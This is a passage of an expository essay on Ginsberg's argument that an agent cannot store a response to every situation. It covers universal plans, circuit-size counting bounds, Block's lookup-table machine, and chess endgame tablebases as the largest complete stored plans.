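# Why an agent cannot store a response to every situation: the argument against universal plans

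## The proposal to store a response to every situation

For every situation an agent could meet, a universal plan specifies an action the agent can take at once. An agent that stored such a plan would not have to work anything out while acting. It would read its sensors, find the entry that matched the readings, and do what the entry prescribed. The idea belongs to automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how machines can choose their own actions to reach a goal. Marcel Schoppers proposed it in 1987 as a way to control robots in unpredictable surroundings. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg objected that the stored plan must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so an agent with interesting problems to solve will have to do some of its thinking while it acts. Schoppers and David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT, replied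 in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, and complexity theorists took up the question in the 1990s.

### What a classical planner produces

Schoppers was departing from the established approach, which researchers call classical planning. *AI Planning* (Hendler, Tate and Drummond, 1990), a survey of the field's first thirty years, describes a planner that takes in three things: a description of the world as it is now (the initial state), a description of the world as somebody wants it to be (the goal), and a list of available actions. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. One of the survey's examples, in the notation of the early planning program STRIPS, is picking up a block. The block must be on the table with nothing on top of it, and the robot's hand must be empty. Afterwards those three facts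 are false, and it is true that the hand is holding the block.

The planner outputs a plan, which in the simplest case is a sequence of actions. It checks a sequence by projecting it forward from the initial state. For each action, it confirms that the preconditions hold in the current state and works out the state the action would produce. If the goal is true after the last action, the sequence is a solution. For example, if block C is on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B, then moving C to the table and then A onto B is a solution.

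This check assumes that nothing except the planned actions changes the world. Suppose after the first step somebody picks up C and sets it on B. The next step is still "move A onto B", but B is no longer clear, and the sequence has no step for that case. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, did not consider a robot reactive if it follows its plan without checking that its operations have their intended effects. She thought this was acceptable for simple tasks in carefully engineered domains, but not for more intelligent agents outside those domains.

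Planners of the period could repair a plan that failed. In the usual arrangement, which Georgeff and Lansky (1987) describe, the planner settles the entire course of action before execution begins and the system monitors the steps as it carries them out. If a step fails to have its effect, the system can return control to the planner, which modifies the plan. This works as long as the planner is quick compared with the world. If it is slow, somebody may have moved C again by the time the repaired plan is ready. There were good reasons to doubt that planners would be quick enough, because planning is a search through a large space of possibilities. Hendler and colleagues report that finding an optimal plan is NP-hard even in a simple blocks world, which means, roughly, that the running time of every known method explodes as the number of blocks grows.

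### A reaction for every arrangement

Several researchers had the same worry at about the same time. Agre and Chapman (1987) argued in *Pengi*, a paper on a program that plays a video game, that the complexity, uncertainty and immediacy of the real world call for improvisation from moment to moment. Like Schoppers, they wanted prompt responses in unpredictable surroundings. But he kept the planner and had it do its work in advance, while they wanted activity that looks planned without explicit models of the world.

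Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, observed that robots reacted to their surroundings only where programmers had written the reactions by hand. He wanted a program to derive the reactions automatically, from the same kind of action descriptions that classical planners use. He therefore gave the planner a goal but not the single initial state that a classical planning problem includes. Without an initial state, the plan can't depend on a particular course of events, so it has to include a reaction for each situation that might come up. Which part of the plan the robot executes then depends on how the environment behaves. Schoppers also described a universal plan as a compact representation of every classical plan for the goal.

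A universal plan for three blocks is small enough to show in full. In this example, a robot arm can only move a block with nothing on top of it, either to the table or onto another clear block. The example ignores the moments when the arm is holding a block, as well as where on the table the blocks stand. Each block rests on the table or on one other block, and carries at most one block, so there are thirteen possible arrangements: one with all three blocks on the table, six with a tower of two and the third block beside it, and six with a tower of three.

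For the goal "A on B", a decision tree can specify an action for each of the thirteen arrangements. It first checks whether A is on B. If not, it checks whether A is clear, then whether B is clear, and makes one more check if the action is still undecided. The table below lists each tower from top to bottom, so "C-A" means C is on top of A.

| Answers | Arrangements with those answers | Action |
|---|---|---|
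| A is on B | A-B with C beside; A-B-C; C-A-B | none, the goal holds |
| A is not on B; A clear; B clear | all three on the table; A-C with B beside; B-C with A beside | move A onto B |
| A is not on B; A clear; B covered; C clear | C-B with A beside | move C to the table |
| A is not on B; A clear; B covered; C covered | A-C-B | move A to the table |
| A is not on B; A covered; B covered | C-B-A | move C to the table |
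| A is not on B; A covered; B clear and on the table | C-A with B beside | move C to the table |
| A is not on B; A covered; B clear and on another block | B-A with C beside; B-A-C; B-C-A | move B to the table |

The robot never needs more than four questions, and if nobody interferes, it reaches the goal from any start in at most three moves. From the earlier starting point (C on A, B beside), it makes the same two moves as the classical planner. If somebody puts C on B after the first move, the tree prescribes moving C back to the table and then A onto B. The robot recovers without having to detect that anything went wrong. If a passer-by helps by putting A on B, the answer to the first question is yes and the robot stops.

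Schoppers's own example also included a baby who knocks the towers down, and his robot had finer actions than "move". His patent *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (1995), filed in 1992, shows how a program can build the tree by working backwards from the goal. To put A on B, the arm must lower A. Before it can do that, B must be clear, the gripper must be holding A, and the arm must be over B. Each of these conditions becomes a subgoal with its own branch. If block Y is on B, the gripper must hold Y to clear B, and to hold Y it must first be around Y, and so on.

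The branches eventually end because a robot pursues a goal only while that goal is false. As the planner moves deeper into the tree, it can assume that more of the goals above are unmet, until it reaches an action whose conditions must already hold. When a task has several goals, the plan also contains rules about their order. For example, to build a tower of A on B on C, the robot must put B on C before it puts A on B, because its arm can't lift B with A on top. Schoppers calls the plan universal because it provides "an appropriate response for virtually all possible situations".

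An agent can consult a tree of this kind quickly even when the tree is very large. Jonsson and Backstrom note in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) that an agent can reach the right entry of a balanced tree in about as many questions as there are yes-or-no facts in the description of the situation. The proposal gains this speed by using more memory, which Schoppers described in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) as the familiar trade of space for time.

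### The function and its storage

Ginsberg defined a universal plan as an arbitrary function u: S → A, where S is the set of situations the agent could be in and A is the set of its primitive actions, meaning those it can execute immediately. "Move C to the table" is primitive if the arm can do it directly. Ginsberg deliberately excluded actions like "think about the situation and decide what to do next", because a table whose every entry amounted to "think" would only describe ordinary planning.

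Because the definition allows an "arbitrary" function, the actions need not be good, or even possible. A function that prescribes moving A onto B in all thirteen arrangements is still a universal plan, even though the arm can't make that move when C is on A. Jonsson and Backstrom thought the definition too general for formal work and tightened it. In their version, the agent must be able to execute any action the plan prescribes for a situation. The plan also uses one special symbol to indicate success in exactly the situations where the goal holds, and another to mark situations it cannot handle.

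The definition also doesn't specify how the agent gets from the situation to the action, and most of the dispute depends on distinguishing that process from the function itself. A pocket calculator's behaviour, for example, matches a function that assigns to each pair of eight-digit numbers their product, but the calculator uses a procedure for multiplying rather than a table with 10¹⁶ entries. Similarly, Ginsberg assumes that some universal plan u describes the intended behaviour of the agent being built. He disputes whether a designer can practicably give the agent an explicit description of the whole of u, as opposed to a method, such as calling a planner, for computing u(s) once the agent is in situation s.

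The existence of the function proves very little, because any agent that responds in a fixed way to its current sensor readings has a universal plan in this weak sense, even one that plans from scratch at every step. The agent must be deterministic, since one that chooses randomly between two moves doesn't match any single function of this kind, and it must be memoryless. Chapman (1989) insisted on the second condition in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, noting that Pengi keeps some record in its visual system of what it has been attending to, so it can act differently on two occasions when its sensor readings are identical. Such an agent fits the definition if the contents of its memory count as part of the situation, but then S is a bigger set and its elements are no longer just sensor readings.

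Rosenschein and Kaelbling made a closely related point in *Integrating planning and reactive control*. They model a control system as a machine that turns a stream of sensory inputs into a stream of outputs, and divide it into a planner and an execution module that both run all the time. The plan is just a set of bits that the planner uses to control the execution module. On this view, the difference between planned and reactive behaviour depends largely on how an observer describes the system, because a system that seems to compute explicit plans can be redescribed as a set of situation-action pairs, and vice versa. That seems right about behaviour, and it means that nobody could settle the argument by watching a robot act. It leaves open how much memory the situation-action pairs would take if written out.

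### Three ways to use a stored plan

Ginsberg sorted the proposals of the time by how much of the function the agent would store. His first option is to store the exact plan, which gives the best action for every situation. He attributed this option to Schoppers and thought it unlikely to work in practice. It does work with three blocks, since the table above is such a plan.

A designer can instead store an approximate universal plan, which gives the agent a response in every situation, though some of the responses are poor. The blocks tree becomes such a plan if it omits the test of whether C is clear and always moves C to the table when A is clear and B is covered. The resulting tree is slightly smaller and is correct in twelve of the thirteen arrangements. In the remaining one, A-C-B, the arm tries to move C while A is on top of it, and an agent without memory will keep trying. Ginsberg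 put Agre and Chapman's work in this category, along with that of Mark Drummond, who co-wrote the planning survey. He considered the approach viable only for what he called precognitive activities, such as locomotion. Chapman rejected the classification, arguing that Pengi's operation involves no plans at all, approximate or otherwise.

Ginsberg's remaining option is to make "plan" the stored action for some situations. In the blocks example, the entry for A-C-B would send the agent to a planner, which would determine that A has to come off first. Ginsberg credited this approach to Nils Nilsson, who represented his plans as circuits. The agent must know which entries it can't trust, and Ginsberg saw only one effective way to ensure this, which was for the designer to label those situations explicitly by storing a call to the planner for each. But "plan" is not a primitive action, so a table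 that includes it is no longer a universal plan by his definition. It is a store of plans that the agent already has. Storing them compactly is a data compression problem, and he thought advocates still had to show that this problem was important.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's architecture is hard to place in this scheme. It contains an exact universal plan, but the plan's input comes from a perception component that may manipulate the raw sensor readings in any way. Ginsberg pointed out that this component could do the planning itself and deliver its result as a "sensor reading" of the form "take action 1 now". The exact plan would then be easy to store, because almost all the planning would already be done.

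*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) reduces the options to two kinds of reactive plan, a distinction on which Ginsberg said all three of them seemed to agree. Pure reactive plans specify an action in every situation. Caching reactive plans specify an action only in some situations and serve mainly to store the results of earlier planning. Universal plans, whether exact or approximate, are pure, while a table with "plan" among its entries is a cache.

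Schoppers is harder to place than the classification suggests, and Ginsberg wrote only that Schoppers "seems to feel" that a completely accurate description is possible. *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, Schoppers's 1989 doctoral thesis, presents universal plans as the extreme case among reaction plans, making no assumptions about the future. But it also describes an executor that can usually find something to do by searching before any planning has taken place, with a planner that adds rules as advice. In his reply to Ginsberg, Schoppers called universal plans "caches", described both the extreme of time and the extreme of space as undesirable, and defended only an increase in space. In the later patent, he accepted that a complete tree might need excessive memory in complicated systems, in which case the robot could regenerate the parts it needed on the fly. Under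 Ginsberg's distinction, this is computing u(s) when the situation arises. The two men's views were probably closer than the titles of their articles suggest, though the patent came after the exchange and can't show what Schoppers would have conceded in 1989.

### What Ginsberg claimed

Ginsberg argued that it is "impractical for an agent to precompute its response to every situation" it could meet. He based his case on how much the agent would have to store, setting aside the labour of working out the responses beforehand. His claim was about domains in general. He accepted that a particular universal plan can be small where the sensors already report something close to the right action. He thought this was true of the simple blocks-world examples in the literature, because a sensor that detects whether a block is clear already provides much of the information the robot needs to choose a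 move.

He did not argue that planning for all the reasonably likely contingencies, or even the "vaguely likely" ones, is impractical, and he wrote that he would not try to. But he denied that preparation could ever be complete enough to make thinking at run time unnecessary. A designer who accepts this can either let the agent replan when it meets a sufficiently unlikely situation or leave its abilities permanently limited by the decisions the designer made when constructing the approximate plan.

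## The counting argument: how large the stored plan must be

Ginsberg's objection rests on a counting argument. The number of possible universal plans grows so much faster than the number of small circuits that small circuits can implement only a tiny fraction of the plans. The proof is a few lines of algebra and requires two assumptions about what the agent senses.

Suppose the agent has n sensors, each of which reports yes or no. Ginsberg assumes that the sensors are independent, so the agent could encounter every combination of readings. Two sensors then give four situations, twenty give about a million, and n give 2^n. He also assumes that the agent can determine what to do from its current readings alone, without memory. Under both assumptions, a universal plan is a table with 2^n rows.

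The first assumption fails even in the three-block world. A robot with one sensor for each question of the form "is X on Y?" has six sensors and 64 combinations of readings, but the blocks have only thirteen possible arrangements, since, for example, A can't be on B while B is on A. How much this weakens the argument depends on how many situations remain possible, and in some domains that number is still enormous.

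### Counting the plans and the circuits

Ginsberg supposes that the agent stores its plan as a circuit of logic gates. Each gate takes two yes-or-no inputs and produces one yes-or-no output. The inputs have four possible combinations, and a type of gate specifies an output for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 types. An AND gate, for example, outputs yes only if both inputs are yes. The circuit reads *n* sensors and ends in *a* actuators, one for each primitive action, and the agent takes an action when the corresponding actuator receives a yes. Ginsberg chose circuits over Schoppers's decision trees because circuits are somewhat more general. A few gates can carry out any test of the form "if p then q, otherwise r".

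Ginsberg lets the agent take any combination of its a actions at once, including none, so there are 2^a possible responses to each situation. A plan picks one response for each of the 2^n situations. These choices are independent, so there are (2^a)^(2^n) possible plans. With one action and two sensors, there are 2^4 = 16 plans. With one action and five sensors, there are 2^32, or more than four billion.

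A description of a circuit with g gates specifies the type of each gate and where each wire starts. Each gate is one of sixteen types, so there are 16^g ways to choose the types. Two wires run into each gate and one into each actuator, 2g + a in all, and each can start at any of the g gates or n sensors, so there are (g+n)^(2g+a) ways to connect the wires. There are therefore at most 16^g (g+n)^(2g+a) circuits. This is an upper limit because many of the descriptions produce the same behaviour.

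Ginsberg's Proposition 1.2 gives these two totals. Each circuit carries out only one plan, so if there are fewer circuits with at most g gates than there are plans, some plans need more than g gates.

### Solving for the number of gates

With a single action (a = 1), setting the two totals equal and taking logarithms to base 2 gives:

2^n = 4g + (2g + 1) log2(g + n)

A strict count adds up the circuits of every size up to g, as Ginsberg does, but circuits of the largest size make up nearly all of the total. With ten sensors, for example, each extra gate multiplies the number of circuits by several hundred thousand.

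The left side of the equation is the number of yes-or-no entries in the plan's table. The right side is the number of bits needed to describe the circuit, with 4 bits for the type of each gate and log2(g + n) bits for each wire. With twenty sensors, the table has 1,048,576 entries and each gate takes about 34 bits, so the two sides are equal at about 31,000 gates. For a typical plan, the circuit description is therefore as long as the table it replaces.

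| Sensors (n) | Situations (2^n) | Gates, from Ginsberg's totals | Gates, without double counting | 2^n/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 62 | 84 | 102 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 31,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^13 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 2.3 × 10^13 |

The fourth column corrects for repetition in Ginsberg's formula. There are g! ways to number a circuit's g gates, and the formula counts each numbering as a separate circuit. Dividing by g! leaves fewer circuits of each size, so the typical plan needs more gates. The corrected figures are close to 2^n/n.

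Ginsberg's Proposition 1.3 gives the expected number of gates as "on the order of" 2^n, where n is the number of sensors. This is too high by a factor of about n, but the error doesn't weaken his argument, because 2^n/n still nearly doubles with each added sensor when n is large.

Circuit theorists had worked out the right rate long before. Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) studied the problem for networks of switches between two terminals. *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, a set of lecture notes by Beame and Sabharwal (2004), states his result for circuit size in general. For any fraction short of 1, such as 99.9 per cent, and for large n, at least that fraction of all yes-or-no functions of n inputs need 2^n/n gates, apart from a comparatively small correction. The notes also give a theorem of Oleg Lupanov, which they date to 1965,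 that no function needs more than about 2^n/n. Lupanov's construction saves gates by cutting the table into strips and building each recurring pattern only once. *On a Modification of Lupanov's Method with More Uniform Distribution of Fan-out*, by Lozhkin and Shiganov, gives the upper bound as 2^n/n multiplied by 1 + (3 log n + a constant)/n, so the proportional excess over 2^n/n shrinks rather slowly as n grows. Together, the bounds mean that a typical plan needs almost as many gates as the worst one.

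Ginsberg notes that his proposition holds whatever the number of actions. The growth is exponential in every case, but the number of gates depends on how many actions there are. For twenty sensors and ten actuators, his totals balance at about 262,000 gates instead of 31,000. Each further sensor still roughly doubles the figure.

He also says that similar arguments apply to decision trees, but he leaves out the count, which is easy to do. A tree with m questions has at most 4^m shapes, each question can be about any of the n sensors, and each of the m + 1 endpoints is labeled "act" or "don't act". For twenty sensors, a typical plan needs about 143,000 questions, nearly three times the 50,000 gates in the table. The tree is larger because it has to repeat a test in every branch that uses the result, while a circuit can send one gate's output to several others.

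### Almost every plan, and no plan in particular

The argument compares the number of possible plans with the number that circuits of a given size can carry out. With twenty sensors and one action, there are 2^1,048,576 possible plans, and circuits of 10,000 gates can carry out at most about 2^306,000 of them. A plan picked at random would have less than one chance in 2^740,000 of fitting in such a circuit. But designers don't pick plans at random, and the argument doesn't show that any particular plan is too big.

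A plan can be as sensitive to its inputs as possible and still fit in a very small circuit. Suppose the agent should act whenever an odd number of the twenty sensors are on. Written as a table, this plan has the full 1,048,576 rows, and changing any one reading changes the action. But a circuit can compute it with nineteen gates. The first gate outputs whether exactly one of the first two sensors is on, the next combines that output with the third sensor in the same way, and so on through the twentieth.

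Proving that a particular function needs a large circuit is much harder than proving that most functions do. According to Umans's lecture slides, *Circuit Lower Bounds*, a random function of n inputs almost certainly needs on the order of 2^n/n gates. For problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check, the slides give 4.5n as the best known lower bound, although complexity theorists believe that some of these problems need exponentially many gates. For twenty inputs, the proven minimum is 90 gates, while a random function would need about 50,000.

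Ginsberg therefore couldn't prove that a particular robot's plan was too big to store. Instead, he shifted the burden of proof. He wrote that anyone who intends to store an exact plan must argue that it can for some reason be described with far fewer gates than one would expect on average. Chapman thought there was plenty of reason to expect this, since real tasks aren't arbitrary functions.

### Allowing the plan to be wrong

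Ginsberg argued that it doesn't help to store a plan slightly different from the ideal one, such as one that moves a robot 1.5 inches where it ought to move 1.6. Lumping all the actions together, so that the circuit only determines whether the robot acts, reduces a to 1, but the count is already exponential at a = 1.

This covers imprecise actions, but the circuit must still get all 2^n decisions right. An approximate universal plan is also allowed to make outright mistakes. Ginsberg's method extends to that case, but he didn't do the calculation, and the one below is not from a published source.

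Let the circuit give the wrong answer in up to a fraction e of the situations. Somebody who had the circuit and a list of its mistakes could reconstruct the exact plan, by running the circuit in every situation and reversing the answers on the list. A typical exact plan takes 2^n bits to specify, so the circuit and the list together must contain about that many. For e up to one half, the list takes at most about H(e) × 2^n bits, where H is the binary entropy:

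H(e) = −e log2(e) − (1 − e) log2(1 − e)

The description of the circuit has to supply the remaining (1 − H(e)) × 2^n bits. For large n, the number of gates falls in roughly the same proportion. If the plan may be wrong in one situation in a hundred, H is about 0.08 and the circuit still needs about 92 per cent of the gates. At one in ten, H is 0.47 and the circuit needs a little over half. At one in four it needs about a fifth. At one in two it needs no gates, because one of the two constant plans ("always act" and "never act") is right in at least half of the situations.

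With twenty sensors, allowing errors in a tenth of the situations reduces the break-even point from about 31,000 gates to 17,000, but adding one more sensor cancels that reduction. Ginsberg's conclusion about approximation therefore holds in a stronger form than he argued for, at least for typical plans.

The calculation gives every situation equal weight, however. A designer who knows that the agent will spend nearly all its time in a small fraction of the situations can confine the plan's mistakes to the others, so a plan that is wrong in most situations may rarely cause a wrong action. Ginsberg allowed for this by exempting planning for reasonably likely contingencies from his criticism.

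### When the response depends on the past

The count so far relies on the second assumption, that the current readings determine the right action, but often they don't. A driver who saw a cyclist a moment ago should still allow for the cyclist when a parked van blocks the view. If the correct response can depend on the whole sequence of readings, a complete table needs a row for every sequence. An agent that reads n binary sensors T times can have 2^(nT) different histories. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations, but ten successive readings of them give 2^100 histories, or about 10^30.

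Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe such an agent in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard AI textbook. Their table-driven agent adds each new percept (everything it senses at one moment) to a list of all its earlier percepts, then looks up the whole list in a table. If there are P possible percepts and the agent receives T of them in its lifetime, the table has P + P^2 + … + P^T entries. Their example in the fourth edition is an automated taxi with a single camera that records 30 frames a second, each of 1080 by 720 pixels with 24 bits of colour, or about 70 megabytes a second. An hour of driving needs a table of more than 10^600,000,000,000 entries, because an hour of this video is about 2 × 10^12 bits and every ten bits add about three decimal digits to the number of entries. For chess, they give at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer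 than 10^80 atoms.

The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a similar machine for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to show that a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent. Programmers write out every sensible conversation up to, say, an hour long. After each remark from its human partner, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and replies with its next line. It would pass for a thoughtful speaker, although the programmers had done all the thinking.

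Such a machine would be absurdly large. If the partner had only a thousand sensible things to type at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10^90 different conversations. Block knew this and replied that his argument needed the machine only to be logically possible. Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that, because the storage grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and the universe can hold only so much information, a machine that keeps up a conversation of ordinary length can't be looking up stored conversations. Hector Levesque made a related point with arithmetic in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). A book listing the answers to every sum of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10^200 entries. No such book could exist, but a short one could explain how to add, and a person who had memorised it would know how to add.

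Shieber's point and Block's are compatible, because Block was asking about the nature of intelligence and made no claim about what anyone could store. Ginsberg's question, however, depends on the size of the table. In Levesque's example, as with the pocket calculator, that size rules out storing the answers one by one but does not rule out a compact procedure.

An agent whose responses depend on its past can summarize that past in m bits of memory instead of storing whole histories. Its response table then has 2^(n+m) rows, however long it has been running.

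### Combinations of readings that cannot occur

The first assumption, independence, fails in almost any real domain. Chapman pointed out that a domain's rules make many theoretically possible inputs impossible. Suppose a chess-playing agent has one yes-or-no sensor for each kind of piece on each square, such as a white knight on f3. With twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, it has 768 sensors and 2^768 possible combinations of readings, or about 10^231. Nearly all of these are impossible in chess, with several pieces on the same square or dozens of kings.

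Kryukov, in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames*, reports John Tromp's proof that there are at most 2^155 chess positions, or about 10^46.7. Gourion (2021), in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams*, found that there are fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal diagrams if no pawn has been promoted. On Tromp's bound, fewer than one in 10^184 combinations of readings can occur.

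Ginsberg's count is easy to repair for a case like this by replacing 2^n with the number of situations that can actually arise. Claude Shannon's rough estimate for chess was 10^43 positions. A typical yes-or-no plan over that many situations would still need more than 10^40 gates. The independence assumption is far from true for chess, but dropping it still leaves a typical plan far too large to store. This count doesn't show whether chess is typical.

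A stored plan can be much smaller than the number of possible sensor readings suggests. Ginsberg's example of a hard problem for a universal planner was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which he thought impractical because there are more than 9! (362,880) situations. The exact number of ways to arrange nine distinct blocks in towers is 4,596,553. A robot with a sensor for each question "is X on Y?" would have 72 sensors and about 5 × 10^21 combinations of readings, but a table with one row per arrangement would take up only a few megabytes, which is easy to store now. Storage becomes a problem again with twenty blocks, which have 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements as a single tower alone.

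### Chess endgames, stored in full

Chess also provides the largest complete stored plans in use. An endgame tablebase covers every position with up to a certain number of pieces, including the two kings, and records whether the side to move wins, draws or loses with perfect play. It usually also records how far away the win is. To choose a move, a program looks up each position it could move to and picks the best, so it doesn't have to search more than one move ahead.

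Programmers build a tablebase by working backwards from checkmate. They first mark every position in which one side is checkmated, then every position from which a player can move into one of those, then every position in which all of the opponent's moves lead to a position already marked, and so on until there are no new positions to mark. The remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the smaller tables first.

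Chess fits the assumption about memory quite well. Kryukov notes that a complete description of a game would include the count of moves towards the fifty-move draw and the history needed to detect repetitions. He argues that a tablebase can leave out the history, because a perfect player never repeats a position on the way to a win, and repetition makes no difference in a drawn position. Programmers can therefore index their tables by position instead of by history, which reduces the number of entries from Russell and Norvig's 10^150 to Tromp's 10^47.

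Kryukov has counted the exact number of chess positions with up to eight pieces, treating mirror images and swaps of colour as the same position. The table below compares his counts with the size of the tablebases in the Syzygy format, which most chess programs use.

| Pieces | Positions | Growth from one piece fewer | Size of the Syzygy files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | – | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 340 times | 4.3 MB |
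| 5 | 25.9 billion | 207 times | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 146 times | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 112 times | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,200 trillion | 90 times | 1.5 to 2 PB (estimate) |

From five pieces on, the files take up about a third of a bit per position. An uncompressed table would need about 1.6 bits just to distinguish wins, draws and losses, so endgames clearly have regularities that a compression program can exploit. But the density has hardly changed as the number of pieces has grown. Compression has reduced the storage several times over, while a single extra piece multiplies it by about a hundred. (Learned chess players need far less storage, at the price of some wrong moves.)

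The Syzygy files also save space by leaving a little work until run time. If a player can draw immediately with a capture, the file may list the position as a loss when that compresses better. The program that reads the file therefore has to check the captures before relying on the entry.

Even these tables include some positions that can't occur in a game. Kryukov says that checking whether a position could arise from the start of a game would take too much computation, so he and the tablebase programmers use simpler tests of legality. One of the longest wins in a recent eight-piece table begins with a king in check from two knights at once, which no single move can produce.

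revoof, in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, announced that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had finished the seven-piece set, which came out in 2018. Eight pieces are still mostly out of reach. In 2025, Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas put a part of the eight-piece set online, limited to positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless somebody captures something, so the programmers could avoid computing most of the other eight-piece tables. Lichess' *Op1*, the announcement of the set by the chess site that hosts it, gives its size as 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes) for some 5 × 10^14 positions. That is 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice. Full eight-piece tables, according to the announcement, are "not on the horizon".

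De Man has since written a program that could in principle produce them on ordinary hardware. In May 2026, posting as syzygy in the thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, he estimated that the complete set would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes across 2,520 tables. By the start of June he had made three, all with unlikely material. The table for four knights against two rooks took under six hours, but it was 48 times smaller than the largest because identical pieces shrink a table. He expected the 792 tables with exactly one pawn to take perhaps a month each, which would be more than sixty years on a single machine like his. Another contributor guessed that a hundred machines could finish within a year for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

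Ginsberg's argument was about storage, but for eight-piece chess, storage may be easier than the computation. De Man thought the real problem was finding somebody willing to host two petabytes, and Koistinen (2026), who plans to attempt the computation himself, replied that he could afford the storage. If the growth factor keeps falling as it has, a ninth piece would multiply the storage by about 75, to more than 100 petabytes.

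## Whether structure in the world makes a complete plan small

Compression makes the chess endgame tables several times smaller, but they still grow about a hundredfold with each extra piece. Chapman and Schoppers expected everyday tasks to have much more structure than chess endgames. If they were right, a plan could cover every situation and still be small, and a count of arbitrary functions would be a poor guide to the functions a robot needs.

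### The same count applied to vision

Chapman pointed out that the count covers circuits for functions in general, so it applies to any computation, not just to choosing actions from sensor readings. For example, there are 2^1,000,000 possible black-and white images of a thousand by a thousand pixels. A typical yes-or-no function of them needs about 2^1,000,000/1,000,000 gates, so by this reasoning nobody could recognise whether an image contains a cat. Chapman's other example was business data processing, which by the same reasoning should on average take work exponential in the number of records. Firms can do it because their records aren't arbitrary and a program can process them one after another in the same way.

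He also cited a result by John Tsotsos about vision. A visual system that works purely upwards from the pixels, with no memory and no constraints on the possible images, would need exponentially many gates. With a small amount of memory, the number of gates needed is only proportional to the number of pixels. The visual system of the game-playing program Pengi uses memory this way.

The parallel shows that a task doesn't necessarily need an enormous circuit just because most functions with as many inputs do, but it doesn't establish that choosing actions is as well structured as seeing. Ginsberg had already granted that a particular plan might be small and had asked for an argument that it was. Chapman replied that he expected the relationship between perception and activity to have the same kind of structure, saying there was "every reason to think" so. He noted that Ginsberg himself relied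 on predictable surroundings when he argued that planning was possible.

Ginsberg argued that the best action can depend on fine details of the situation, and he saw no reason to believe that plans so sensitive to their inputs would have short descriptions. One of his examples used the baby from Schoppers's blocks world. While the robot fetches a second block, the baby moves the first. The robot puts it back, and the baby moves it again. A person would soon try something else, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on where the baby is and even on whose baby it is, since people can discipline their own children more effectively. Similarly, the right move in chess may change if one piece is on a neighboring square instead.

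But sensitivity is weak evidence of size. The circuit that checks whether an odd number of sensors are on is sensitive to every sensor, yet it needs only nineteen gates. The baby example illustrates a different problem, that few designers would have thought of the bathroom.

### One reaction for a class of situations

Schoppers defended universal plans in 1989 as caches of reactions for classes of situations, such as "some block is on B". His planner handled that class with a single branch, which removes whichever block is on B. With twenty blocks, that branch replaces nineteen separate ones. Jonsson and Backstrom summarise his defence as the observation that planning problems have structure, which a planner can exploit to build small, effective universal plans. They found both sides of the debate ingenious, but thought that it had not settled the question by formal standards.

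Ginsberg opened his rejoinder by distinguishing pure from caching reactive plans, but that distinction doesn't refute Schoppers's point that a plan with one reaction per class of situations can cover every situation and still have few entries.

In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, Schoppers (1994) rejected Ginsberg's estimate because it assumed independent inputs. He based a new one on w, the number of combinations of readings that can occur. On this estimate, the average plan size grows as w/log w, which matches the earlier 2^n/n when every combination is possible. For a blocks world with N blocks, he put w at roughly N^N, but his universal plans grew only as N^3. For twenty blocks, ignoring constant factors, w/log w gives about 10^24 and N^3 gives 8,000. He attributed the difference to variables like Y, which the agent binds to particular objects while acting.

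He also derived a general estimate for plans with variables:

expected size ≈ (w/log w)^(1/k), where k = log_p(p + (b − 1)v)

Here p is the number of preconditions per action, v is how many of them introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. The plan can be pictured as a tree. Without variables, each precondition that introduces one, such as "some block", needs b branches instead of one, so an action leads to p + (b − 1)v branches rather than p. With three preconditions, one new variable and twenty objects, an action has 22 branches without variables and three with them. The exponent is then about 0.36, so using variables shrinks a plan with a billion entries to about 1,600.

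But variables don't guarantee a small plan. If b grows with the number of blocks while p and v stay fixed, the formula only reduces N^N to roughly p^N, which is still exponential. The cubic growth must therefore depend partly on something specific to the blocks world.

### Fruitcake with ordinary sensors

Ginsberg made one exception to his verdict on stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake". He allowed that a universal plan might be practical if the sensors supplied something more useful than "the block labeled k is clear".

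Nils Nilsson had already produced a universal plan for this problem by adding two kinds of sensor. One reported how much of the word was in place, and the other reported which block had to move first to clear a given block. With these readings, the robot can follow a simple rule. If the next letter and the top of the tower are both clear, it stacks the letter; otherwise, it moves the block that the second sensor indicates. Ginsberg found it "hardly surprising" that a plan existed given such sensors, since they had been designed specifically for the task.

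He was right about where the work was going on, but there wasn't much of it. A small circuit can solve the problem from the 72 ordinary sensors that report whether X is on Y. (The construction here is not from the exchange.) Count a block as in place if it and everything beneath it are where the finished tower needs them. The plan then has two rules:

1. If a clear block is on top of another block and is not in place, move it to the table.
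2. If there is no such block, put the next letter on the tower.

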